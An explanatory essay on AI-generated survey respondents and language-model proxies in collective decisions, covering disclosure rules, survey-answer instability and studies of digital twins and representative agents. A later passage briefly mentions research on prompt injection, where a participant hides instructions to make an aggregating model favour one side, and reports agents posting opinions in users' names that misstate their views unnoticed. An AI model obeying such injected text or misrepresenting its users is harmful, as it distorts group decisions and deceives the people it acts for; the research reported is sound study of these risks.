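Readers may not realise that a published figure came from simulated people. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and nurses. New Statesman (2026) reports that the figure came from Aaru, a New York company that bases its predictions on AI-generated personas.

Three months later the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, changed its rules. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) states that researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" to describe data created by AI, and that digital twins and synthetic respondents are not research participants. When researchers release results, they have to disclose:

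- whether the sample was human, AI-generated or mixed, and if it was mixed, that not all participants were human
- how they generated any AI responses
- how many human responses they collected from each source
- which tasks AI performed, including producing estimates, and at what steps people checked its work
- the limitations of any AI tools they used

The rules also cover prediction-powered inference, because it uses AI to help produce the estimate. The most useful item for readers is the number of human responses, because they can use it to work out how precise the result could be without the model.

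The ICC/ESOMAR international code (2025) is mandatory for members of ESOMAR, a global association of market researchers, and for members of other associations that adopt it. It also makes clients responsible for ensuring that their contractors comply. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, anyone publishing findings must tell the public if they used synthetic data or AI.

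AAPOR's code applies only to its members, and firms choose whether to join its *Transparency Initiative*, a public pledge to meet AAPOR's disclosure standards. Neither sets a standard of accuracy. A firm that doesn't know whether anyone validated the AI's output can comply by disclosing that it doesn't know.

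## What does a survey answer say about the person who gave it?

Researchers who score a copy against people's real answers, or use those answers to correct it, treat the answers as the truth. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether many survey answers express an opinion at all, because people often give a different answer when asked the same question again.

### People who change their answers

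The argument began with Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins. Converse estimated from voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

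If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been a better guide to the third than the first interview was. In fact the two were equally good. Converse concluded that the public contains one set of people with a fixed opinion and another set who answer at random. If a share $s$ has a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

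$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 13 people in 20 repeat their earlier answer, $s$ is 0.3. Under the model, this means 30% of people have a settled view and another 35% match their earlier answer by luck. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a few people really had changed their minds on those.

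Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed people's inconsistent answers to vague survey questions. Someone with a stable opinion that falls between two vaguely worded options may choose one this year and the other next year. Achen estimated the size of this measurement error and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data.

Converse had already considered whether the questions were bad. He found that people who had brought up a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared. That doesn't rule out Achen's explanation, because people who know a subject well may also be better at interpreting a vague question.

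### Answers made on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They thought Converse's claim was too extreme except on the most abstract issues, and that "measurement error" was only a name for unexplained variation. In their theory, most people have considerations, or reasons, on both sides of most issues. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily.

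In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people about government jobs, services and aid to Black Americans, and what went through their minds. In May, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When interviewers asked people to think about the main ideas in a question before answering it, about three quarters showed some sign of being torn.

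Suppose the woman who drives forty miles to work might recall many considerations about a fuel tax, 70% of them against it. If she answers based on the first one that comes to mind, she opposes the tax 70% of the time, and two of her answers agree 58% of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she opposes it 78% of the time, and two of her answers agree 66% of the time. Thinking a little more makes her look more consistent, even though her feelings are just as mixed.

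*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) attributes much of the instability to randomness in people themselves. In most of its surveys, people chose between two options described by lists of features, answered several similar questions, and then answered the first one again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes. Rewriting four questions from the American National Election Studies to remove known faults made no significant difference, and neither did putting the same priming question before both versions.

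In another experiment, the researchers told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote in four such contests. Anyone trying to pick the better candidate as often as possible should choose A every time, but 45% of people didn't. This is weaker evidence than the repeated questions, since people may split their votes to spread the risk.

Achen's explanation may also account for some of their results. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Seven options give people more ways to differ from their first answer, but the question is also hard to follow.

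### A copy can be steadier than its original

Retesting people gives only a rough idea of how accurate a copy could be, because that also depends on how the wavering is spread among them. Suppose 23% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question when asked again. If 54% have fixed opinions and 46% answer at random, as in Converse's model, a perfect copy would be right 77% of the time. If instead everyone wavers equally, each person gives their usual answer about 87% of the time, and a perfect copy would be right that often.

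Suppose 100 people with the same profile each answer a question once, and they split 50 to 50. Half of them may be firmly in favour and half firmly against, or all 100 may be undecided. A model trained to copy their answers can't distinguish these cases, because the training objective leads to a probability of 0.5 in both. A party trying to win these people over would want to know which case is true, and would have to ask the same people twice to find out.

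A copy that always gives its most likely answer will also be more consistent than the person. Jenke and King put their questions to 1,500 respondents simulated with Anthropic's Claude, matched to the real ones on traits such as age, race, party and past vote. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the real ones did. This may be partly because Claude relies on party, and Converse found that people's party loyalty was far steadier than their answers on any policy. An organiser who gets the same answer about spending from the teacher's copy ten times might wrongly conclude that the teacher has made up their mind.

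### The wording is part of the answer

The General Social Survey has long asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In 1985, it asked some respondents about "assistance to the poor" and others about "welfare". In the first group, 64.7% said "too little", compared with 19.3% in the second, according to Tom Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987).

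Smith, who worked on the survey, thought the gap probably arose because "welfare" made people think of waste and bureaucracy. He also considered whether the word was a code for race, but racial attitudes predicted the answers about equally well with both wordings, so they couldn't explain the gap. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports that the gap remained in 2018, at 73.2% to 23.6%. In the same year, 54.7% wanted more spent on "solving the problems of the big cities" but only 21.7% on "assistance to big cities". Smith and Son think people prefer wording that implies the spending will achieve a result.

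The effect of a word depends on the rest of the question. When YouGov asked Americans about government programmes and the people who use them, it replaced "welfare" with "assistance" for half the respondents and found no significant difference in the answers. "Assistance" alone doesn't mention the poor, and YouGov didn't ask whether the government should spend more.

Earlier questions also affect people's answers. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia, 73% were willing. Presumably, many who had just approved of American reporters in Russia felt they should allow communist reporters in the United States.

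A copy's profile therefore needs to include the exact wording of the questions behind it, and sometimes their order. If a record shows only that a man wants less spent on welfare, a model could easily predict that he wants less spent on the poor, which would be wrong for many Americans. A researcher who asks each question in a fresh prompt can't reproduce the order effect of the reporters question. Researchers also can't assume that a copy reacts to a question's form as people do, since models have tended to pick the option labeled A and people don't share that tendency.

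### Acceptable answers and actual conduct

People also adjust their answers to whoever is listening. Suppose 30 of 100 residents oppose a homeless shelter on their street, but 10 of those 30 tell an interviewer that they support it. A copy that reproduces all 100 answers would get a perfect score but underestimate the opposition in a secret ballot by 10 percentage points. The score would miss this error because the copy is tested against the same distorted answers. A chatbot's training to give agreeable answers could increase the distortion.

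The organisers of deliberative polls try to limit this pressure. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues with balanced information, and then answers again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains that participants give their final views in confidential questionnaires and that moderators never ask for a show of hands. A copy trained on those answers would poorly predict what the same people would say in front of their neighbours.

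A truthful answer may still be a poor predictor of what a person does, as with the respondent who supports a tax on flights but flies six times a year. People's behavior can also change without a lasting change in their opinions. According to PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, participants in a deliberative poll eventually went back to their old views but were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run. Testing a copy only on their opinions would miss that effect.

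### What discussion changes

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. The participants read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without the discussions, and their views barely changed.

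| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Continue protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.64 | 6.11 | 8.74 | 9.25 |
| Use taxes or other market incentives to cut emissions | 4.2 | 5.19 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Green New Deal | 3.5 | 2.96 | 8.1 | 7.94 |

The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On emissions, the average Republican went from slightly against taxes or market incentives to slightly in favour. But discussion didn't always bring the parties closer, and neither party's view of the Green New Deal changed significantly. At a similar event about climate and energy in 2021, support for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 rose from 53.7% to 65.6%, according to *America in One Room*, an account on the German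 site Bürgerrat.

A copy built from the first questionnaire can get many of the second answers wrong even if it matches every first answer. The set it should match depends on its purpose. The first answers are more useful for predicting a vote tomorrow, and the second for finding out what people would think if they had time to consider an issue.

Giving the copies the briefing materials might not produce the second set of answers. Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received only the information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all. If the copies changed their answers after reading the materials, they would be doing something that people mostly didn't do.

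The changes may not last either. According to Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers of the climate event said that people return to their old opinions "to some degree" afterwards.

### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose a survey asks about a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, and two neighbours say they oppose it. One is the woman who drives forty miles each way to work. Burning a gallon of fuel releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the tax would add about 44 cents a gallon. If she commutes 230 days a year in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon, she would pay about $330 more a year. The other neighbour works from home and would pay very little, but he opposes the tax because he thinks the government shouldn't use taxes to influence what people buy.

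The government then changes the plan and promises to return the money as an equal payment of $500 a year to every adult. The woman is now about $170 better off, leaving aside other prices, and she changes her mind. The payment doesn't affect her neighbour's objection, so he still says no.

Now suppose a model has learned from thousands of answers about the original tax. Two rules fit the neighbours' answers equally well:

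- oppose the tax if it costs more than the payment
- oppose the tax whatever the payment is

Nobody received a payment under the original plan, so both rules give "oppose" for both people. The training objective depends only on the probability of the recorded answers, so it can't distinguish between the rules. Collecting answers to the same question from more people wouldn't help. If the two neighbours also have the same profile, their copies must make the same prediction about the new plan, and one copy will be wrong.

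If her profile included her commute, a model could tell them apart, but it would still have to learn that the commute is the reason. The most direct evidence would be answers from the same people about the tax both with and without a payment. The researcher could also ask people why they oppose the tax, as Zaller and Feldman's interviewers did.

People's stated reasons also need some caution. In the 1987 study, the thoughts people reported correlated at about 0.7 with their answers when they reported them after answering, but at only about 0.4 when they reported them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the answers. Some people may also have found reasons for an answer they had already given.

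### How quickly a copy goes out of date

Even a copy with the right reasons will become less accurate as people and events change, faster on some subjects than on others. According to Smith and Son, the share of Americans who wanted more spent on parks and recreation stayed between 30% and 37% from 1984 to 2018. A copy from the 1980s would have done well on that question for decades.

The share who wanted more spent on improving the condition of Black Americans also looked fairly stable for a long time, staying between 26% and 41% from 1973 to 2014. It then rose from 33.8% in 2014 to 51.2% in 2016 and 56.9% in 2018. A synthetic sample that matched the 2014 results perfectly would have been 23 points too low by 2018, and the rise would have been hard to predict from the previous forty years of surveys.

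Opinion can also change and then change back. The share who wanted more spent on defence rose from 29.8% in 1978 to 60.9% in 1980, then fell to 31.2% in 1982. A copy built in 1978 would have been badly wrong in 1980 and nearly right again in 1982, so we can't judge a copy's accuracy by its age alone.

The General Social Survey figures come from different people each time, so they show only the net change. If 40% of people move one way and 17% move the other, the total changes by 23 points, just as it would if 23% moved one way and everyone else stayed put. A model's copy of a person's opinions can therefore go out of date faster than the totals suggest.

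A researcher can check whether a set of copies is still accurate by asking some of the original people again. A changed answer doesn't always mean a changed opinion, since 23% of people in Jenke and King's surveys changed their answers within minutes. Comparing the totals helps because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If the copies are out of date, switching to a new model won't fix them while the profiles are still old. Updating the profiles may not be enough either, if the model's training data ended before the event that changed people's minds.

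### What elections and polls already count

Much of this criticism could also apply to ordinary polls and elections. A ballot doesn't record why someone voted as they did, or whether they decided in the booth. A poll would have counted the teacher as supporting more spending in May and cuts in June. If institutions accept stated answers without checking how settled they are, it seems unfair to demand more from a copy.

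Stated answers also contain real information. Jenke and King argue that people have views on major issues, because decades of surveys have produced consistent findings that random answers couldn't. They add that deliberate attempts to change people's minds usually fail. Individuals' wavering mostly cancels out when their answers are added together, so it matters much less for a total than for any one person.

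This is a good defence of using a copy to forecast how people will soon answer a particular question. A copy can predict a total without information about people's reasons, as long as the question and the circumstances stay the same. But an election also lets people respond to what has changed since they were last asked. In a referendum on the carbon tax, the woman could hear about the $500 payment the night before and vote yes. A copy built from her earlier answers would probably still predict that she would vote no.

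## Can a copy stand in for someone in a collective decision?

A proxy is an agent, human or artificial, that takes part in a decision in someone else's place. How well it does its job depends on how closely it matches the person and on how the group turns its members' contributions into a decision. If a copy wrongly voted no on the new carbon tax for the woman with the long commute, the error would almost never change the result of a national referendum, but it could change the decision of a committee of five.

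Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, single out two studies that tried to make a language model represent a person. Jarrett and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used language models to replace members of small discussion groups in the UK. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used them to predict which policies Brazilians would choose. Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions.

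### The same words or the same result

Jarrett and colleagues first set out what a collective decision consists of:

| | Symbol | In their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | $i = 1, \dots, n$ | three to five people |
| Situation | $x$ | the question or draft statement in front of them |
| Behaviour | $\pi_i(u \mid x)$ | what participant $i$ writes in response |
| Mechanism | $\tau$ | a model that turns everyone's text into a group statement |
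| Outcome | $\omega$ | the final group statement |
| Payoff | $g_i(\omega, \theta_i)$ | how far participant $i$, with preferences $\theta_i$, agrees with it |

A digital clone gives every possible response the same probability as the person would, in every situation. If $\pi^*$ is the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the clone's, then $\tilde\pi(u \mid x) = \pi^*(u \mid x)$ for every response $u$ and situation $x$. Behaviour cloning aims for this match, but Jarrett and colleagues argue that it is both too strong and too weak a standard for judging a representative.

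It is too strong because some differences don't matter. The woman might write that the tax "hits people who drive to work", and her proxy might write that it "is unfair to commuters". If the mechanism responds only to the meaning, both sentences lead to the same group statement. Each response $u = (u_\parallel, u_\perp)$ has a relevant part and an irrelevant part, and only $u_\parallel$ has to match. Researchers can't test that part alone because nobody has a reliable way to separate it from the rest.

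It is too weak because a proxy that is slightly off at each step can lead the discussion somewhere the person wouldn't have taken it, and its errors then compound. This objection doesn't apply to a perfect clone, but every real clone is imperfect.

Their alternative is to compare results. Let $f(\pi, \tau)$ be the distribution of outcomes when people with behaviour $\pi$ go through mechanism $\tau$. The proxy represents the person if the outcomes are worth the same to the participants on average:

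$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\, g_i(\omega,\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\, g_i(\omega,\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

They call this representational equivalence, and prove that every perfect clone meets it but that other proxies can too. To prove the second claim, they take a proxy that has the person's content but always writes in one fixed style. It is not a perfect clone, because the person's style varies. But if payoffs don't depend on style, the expected payoff at the last step is the same for the proxy as for the person, so it is also the same one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

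The full definition is stricter than the equation. It takes the largest gap in expected value over a set of mechanisms and a set of payoff functions, so its strictness depends on how large those sets are. Suppose the woman values having no tax at 10, the tax with the $500 payment at 5, and the tax without it at 0. If she took part herself, the group would choose the tax with the payment. With her proxy, the group is equally likely to choose no tax or the tax without the payment. Her expected value is 5 in either case, so the proxy passes if this is the only payoff function, even though the group never makes the decision it would have made with her. Adding a second payoff function that gives a point only for the tax with the payment would reveal the difference.

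### Replacing people in a discussion

The experiment used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. Each group considered a contested question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Participants wrote their opinions separately, and a mediator drafted a statement meant to win as much agreement as possible. Each participant then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The mediator was the Habermas Machine, a 70-billion-parameter language model that a team including several of the same researchers had trained to find consensus.

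Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the critiques. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on the critiques of 1,828 participants, then tested them on 462 others who had discussed different questions. For each test participant, a model received the draft, the person's own opinion on the question, and what they had written about other questions. The model therefore had to predict only how the person would react to the draft, which is much easier than predicting their opinion from a profile.

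In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. Before fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model doubted that the tax would help at all. After fine-tuning, it agreed with the draft and warned that a severe tax would make people leave. The small fine-tuned model agreed with the draft and praised its nuance but didn't mention the participant's worry.

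The small model predicted a person's real critiques best when given that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. It did much worse when given demographic traits instead, and adding those traits to the opinions and critiques made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave the mediator the proxies' critiques and compared the revised statements with those based on the participants' own critiques. Expected payoffs fell little or not at all with fine-tuned proxies, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group, but fell significantly with untrained ones. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, to score the statements. The small untrained model came within 13% of the best possible score when it replaced one person, but the gap grew to 30% when it replaced everyone. In that case, the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

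### When nobody listens to the proxy

A bad proxy did so little damage on its own partly because the mediator tended to disregard critiques that were far from the rest. This shows a weakness in the definition. If a mechanism ignores a participant, the outcome is the same whatever their proxy writes, so even a proxy that writes nonsense counts as equivalent to them.

Voting has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each of the other four independently votes yes with probability 0.8. The fifth vote changes the outcome only if the others split two to two, which happens about 15% of the time. A proxy for the fifth member that always voted against their wishes would still leave the committee's decision unchanged about 85% of the time.

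People whose views differ from the group's are probably the most likely to write an outlying critique. A test based on outcomes is therefore least able to detect bad proxies for the people who most need a good one. Testing each proxy under several mechanisms would help, particularly if one of them let the participant it represents decide alone. The definition allows for several mechanisms, but the experiment had only one mediator.

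The payoffs also came from a model rather than from people's own judgements. The model had 1 billion parameters and estimated how much each participant would agree with a statement. It belonged to the same family as the proxies and could have made the same mistakes, such as missing a reservation in an otherwise favourable opinion. Jarrett and colleagues say that people would have to confirm the results. They recommend using the proxies in simulations, so that designers can improve a decision procedure before real people use it, and warn against letting the proxies take over decisions for which people should be accountable.

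### Augmented democracy in Brazil

The Brazilian study starts from a different problem, which is that voters in an election choose between bundles of policies. A person who likes most of a candidate's programme can't vote against the rest. Voting on every policy separately would take more time than most people have. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen trains a software agent that works out what they would want on each issue.

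*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) recounts the first test of this idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed volunteers pairs of policies from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each, or 1.5% of the pairs, so an agent would have to predict their choices on the rest.

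The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the choices of the other half. Llama-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral and Falcon 69% each. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The models predicted participants' choices better than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule predicts that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and a policy that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and Llama-2 was about 15 percentage points more accurate. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

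This shows that the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but it may have been only which proposals are popular. If three quarters of people prefer clean energy to privatising state companies, a rule that picks clean energy for everyone is right 75% of the time. The models could learn such majorities from the training half, but the bundle rule couldn't. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that always picks the proposal that won more often among the training participants. In the digital twin studies, a similar rule that gave everyone the average answer often beat the copies.

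All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives or centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. In a collective decision, lower accuracy can reduce a group's influence. Suppose two groups of the same size each support a proposal by 80% to 20%. If the agents are right 90% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second, and their mistakes are random, they will show 74% support in the first group and 62% in the second. The second group's margin in favor of the proposal falls from 60 points to 24.

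### What the agents knew about their owners

The thesis calls its agents personalised digital twins, but in the main test the models were given only a participant's demographic traits, such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two left-wing 26-year-old men with master's degrees, both living in Rio de Janeiro, would get the same prediction for every pair of policies.

These agents are therefore demographic personas. An accuracy of 77% shows how well a model can guess someone's views from their traits and the general popularity of the proposals. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent can learn one citizen's views. Two people with the same traits would have the same agent, even if one had carefully compared 33 pairs of policies and the other had only filled in the form about their age and education. Gudiño-Rosero concedes that this is a minimal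 way to represent a person and that digital twins can now include far more.

In some of the study's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from other choices by the same participants. This improved the estimates of the group's overall preferences more than demographic traits did, and the thesis suggests that knowing people's own choices was the reason. But the published comparison uses group totals, so it doesn't show how well the model predicted individuals.

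The agents did well at estimating totals from very few people. The researchers scored each proposal by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$. A random 5% of the participants is about 13 people. Together they made roughly 440 choices, so each proposal came up about 13 times, and a win rate near one half had a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Win rates from this sample explained about 30% of the variance in the win rates from all 267 people. The researchers then trained the models on the sample, used them to predict the choices of about 50 other participants, and added the predictions to the real answers. This raised the variance explained to about 75%.

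Pooling real and predicted answers brings the model's errors into the estimate, but with 13 people the random error was so large that pooling still improved the estimate. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. The estimates were for the website's volunteers, who leaned left, so the result doesn't show that answers from 13 Brazilians, combined with a model's predictions, can replace a national poll.

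Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models aren't ready for a full system of augmented democracy, partly because their choices can depend on which policy comes first. In some tests, a model made the same choice less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order. A citizen whose agent behaved like this could win or lose a vote because of the order of the policies on the ballot.

### Generative social choice

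Both studies replace an absent participant with a proxy. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead ask real people for their opinions, then use a model to predict how those people would rate statements they haven't read. They developed this method to summarise many opinions in a few statements, each representing an equal share of the people.

They define a fair summary mathematically. Suppose five statements represent 100 people, with 20 people assigned to each. The summary is unfair if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each would rate their assigned statement below it. A summary with no such group satisfies balanced justified representation.

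The procedure needs a model that can predict how a given person would rate a given statement and write a statement that a group of people would rate highly. In the first round, the procedure looks for a statement that 20 of the 100 people would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns those 20 to the statement, then repeats the process with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the result is always fair if the model does both tasks perfectly.

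To find out how close a real model comes, the researchers asked 100 Americans to write about abortion and to rate five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o read each person's answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. This fell only to 83.3% when the ratings were two people's ratings of the same statement, so the model could tell people apart and not just recognise popular statements. This is better evidence about individuals than the Brazilian test offers, but the people had written at length about the exact subject of the predictions.

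The finished summary had five statements, which a new sample of 100 Americans rated. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A summary that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt did almost as well, with 78. The difference was clearer on the test of fairness, where the largest group with grounds for complaint had five members under the new method and nine under the simple prompt, both well below the 20 people matched to each statement.

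Those raters weren't the people whose opinions went into the summary. The result shows that five statements can cover the range of American opinion on abortion, but not that the model accurately represented any of the original 100 people. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend having participants vote on the five statements and on others they write themselves, and adopting the summary only if none of the participants' statements reveals a group that was treated unfairly. Under this procedure, the model's predictions help draft the proposal and people decide whether to accept it.

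The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops the strong assumption that the model is perfect. Its procedure still guarantees approximate fairness if predicted ratings are wrong by a limited amount. For the guarantee to protect a group, the group may have to be somewhat larger than its proportional size or prefer the alternative by a wider margin, and the protection weakens gradually as the errors grow. People can run the procedure without knowing how large the errors are, but they have to measure them to know how strong the guarantee is.

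They also divide the summary's length in proportion to how many people hold each view. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite view, a 100-word summary should give about 90 words to the first. Two statements of equal length would mention both views but make them look equally common.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to a chatbot's answers. It analyses a system in which a chatbot consults simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. The system might keep simulations of 1,000 people drawn at random from a country and consult ten of them for each question. The researchers prove that such a small selection can approximately represent the whole population, but how well it does so depends on the gap between each simulation and its person. Their experiments couldn't measure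 that gap. They tested whether the selected simulations represented the other simulations, and their method did this better than random selection. If all 1,000 simulations overstated party loyalty, the ten selected would overstate it too.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives an idea of the effects of poor predictions. In its simulated votes, language models wrote good common-ground statements for a population when they had information about it. Without that information, their statements were significantly worse than those chosen by a method that sampled people's preferences.

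### Agents that take part while people are away

Since then, researchers have let people use agents of their own. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name and rank proposed group statements. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can read and change everything afterwards, unlike the people Jarrett and colleagues simulated.

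The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more unusual views. But the pattern fits the explanation that agents fell back on the model's default answers when their notes didn't cover the subject.

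The right to make corrections did little to prevent this. Only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an agent can join a discussion without its user knowing, so many had probably never read what it wrote. Correcting the notes affects only future contributions, so a user whose agent has misstated their view in 30 discussions still has to find and fix each of those opinions.

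In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to compare three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone.

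| | Average satisfaction, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part in person | 7.6 |
| An agent speaks for them | 6.9 |
| A single model decides | 6.1 |

The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. On perceived fairness they closed 82%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled".

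Satisfaction is a different test from the one Jarrett and colleagues proposed. Each person went through the three procedures on different topics, so the study can't show whether an agent got the budget its owner would have got in person. People may also be poor judges of an agent they helped to make. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a project in which people developed agents to represent their energy preferences, warns that taking part may lead people to trust the agents too much.

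In another 5,947 discussions, agents represented simulated people. Anthis and colleagues scored how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted by subtracting half the total difference between the two budgets from 100. If someone wants to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

Agents had more influence when they spoke later in the discussion or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or ask for specific numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 got more of what they wanted than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large got less. Two people with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because one had a better model or had told their agent to be less cooperative. Limits on message length and a random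 speaking order would remove some of these advantages, but not the differences between models.

People could also learn to exploit their agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models this as a game in which people choose strategically what to reveal to their agents. In the budget discussions, telling an agent to exaggerate its owner's wishes gained less influence than having it state them plainly, so this tactic may not work. Gudiño-Rosero also studies prompt injection, in which a participant hides instructions in their text to make the model that combines everyone's views favour one side.

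Agents that debate each other may also reach different conclusions than people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of several models, the researchers built 498 agents from real participants' answers to the first survey. The agents didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Before any discussion, between 29% and 89% of the agents that took a side favoured finishing the reactors, depending on the model. If the agents had made the decision, the choice of model could have determined whether the reactors were finished. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reflect alone.

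## Does predicting a person's views amount to representing that person?

The agents in the South Korean test were poor stand-ins for the panel because they got its members' views wrong. Suppose instead that the woman with the long commute had a copy that always gave the answer she would give. A city council asks the copy about a fuel tax, counts its answer as her vote and never contacts her. The council is right about what she thinks, but she may not know that a vote took place. Whether anyone has represented her depends on what it means to represent someone.

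### Four senses of representation

Most later writers start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's account in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she took the basic meaning of "represent" to be "make present again" and distinguished four views of how one person can do this for another. The table applies each view to a language model's copy of a person's opinions.

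| Sense | What it depends on | What a perfectly accurate copy offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | People authorise the representative and can hold them to account | Nothing by itself | Her permission, and a way for her to correct or remove it |
| Descriptive | The representative resembles the people represented | Her exact opinions | Her experience, and a stake in the result |
| Symbolic | The people represented accept someone as standing for them | A possible reason to accept it | Her acceptance |
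| Substantive | The representative acts in people's interest | A reliable guide to what she wants | Judgement about when her wishes and interests differ |

The copy comes closest to representing her by resembling her, but the resemblance is only partial. It would repeat her complaint about the cost of driving to work, although it doesn't drive and won't pay the tax.

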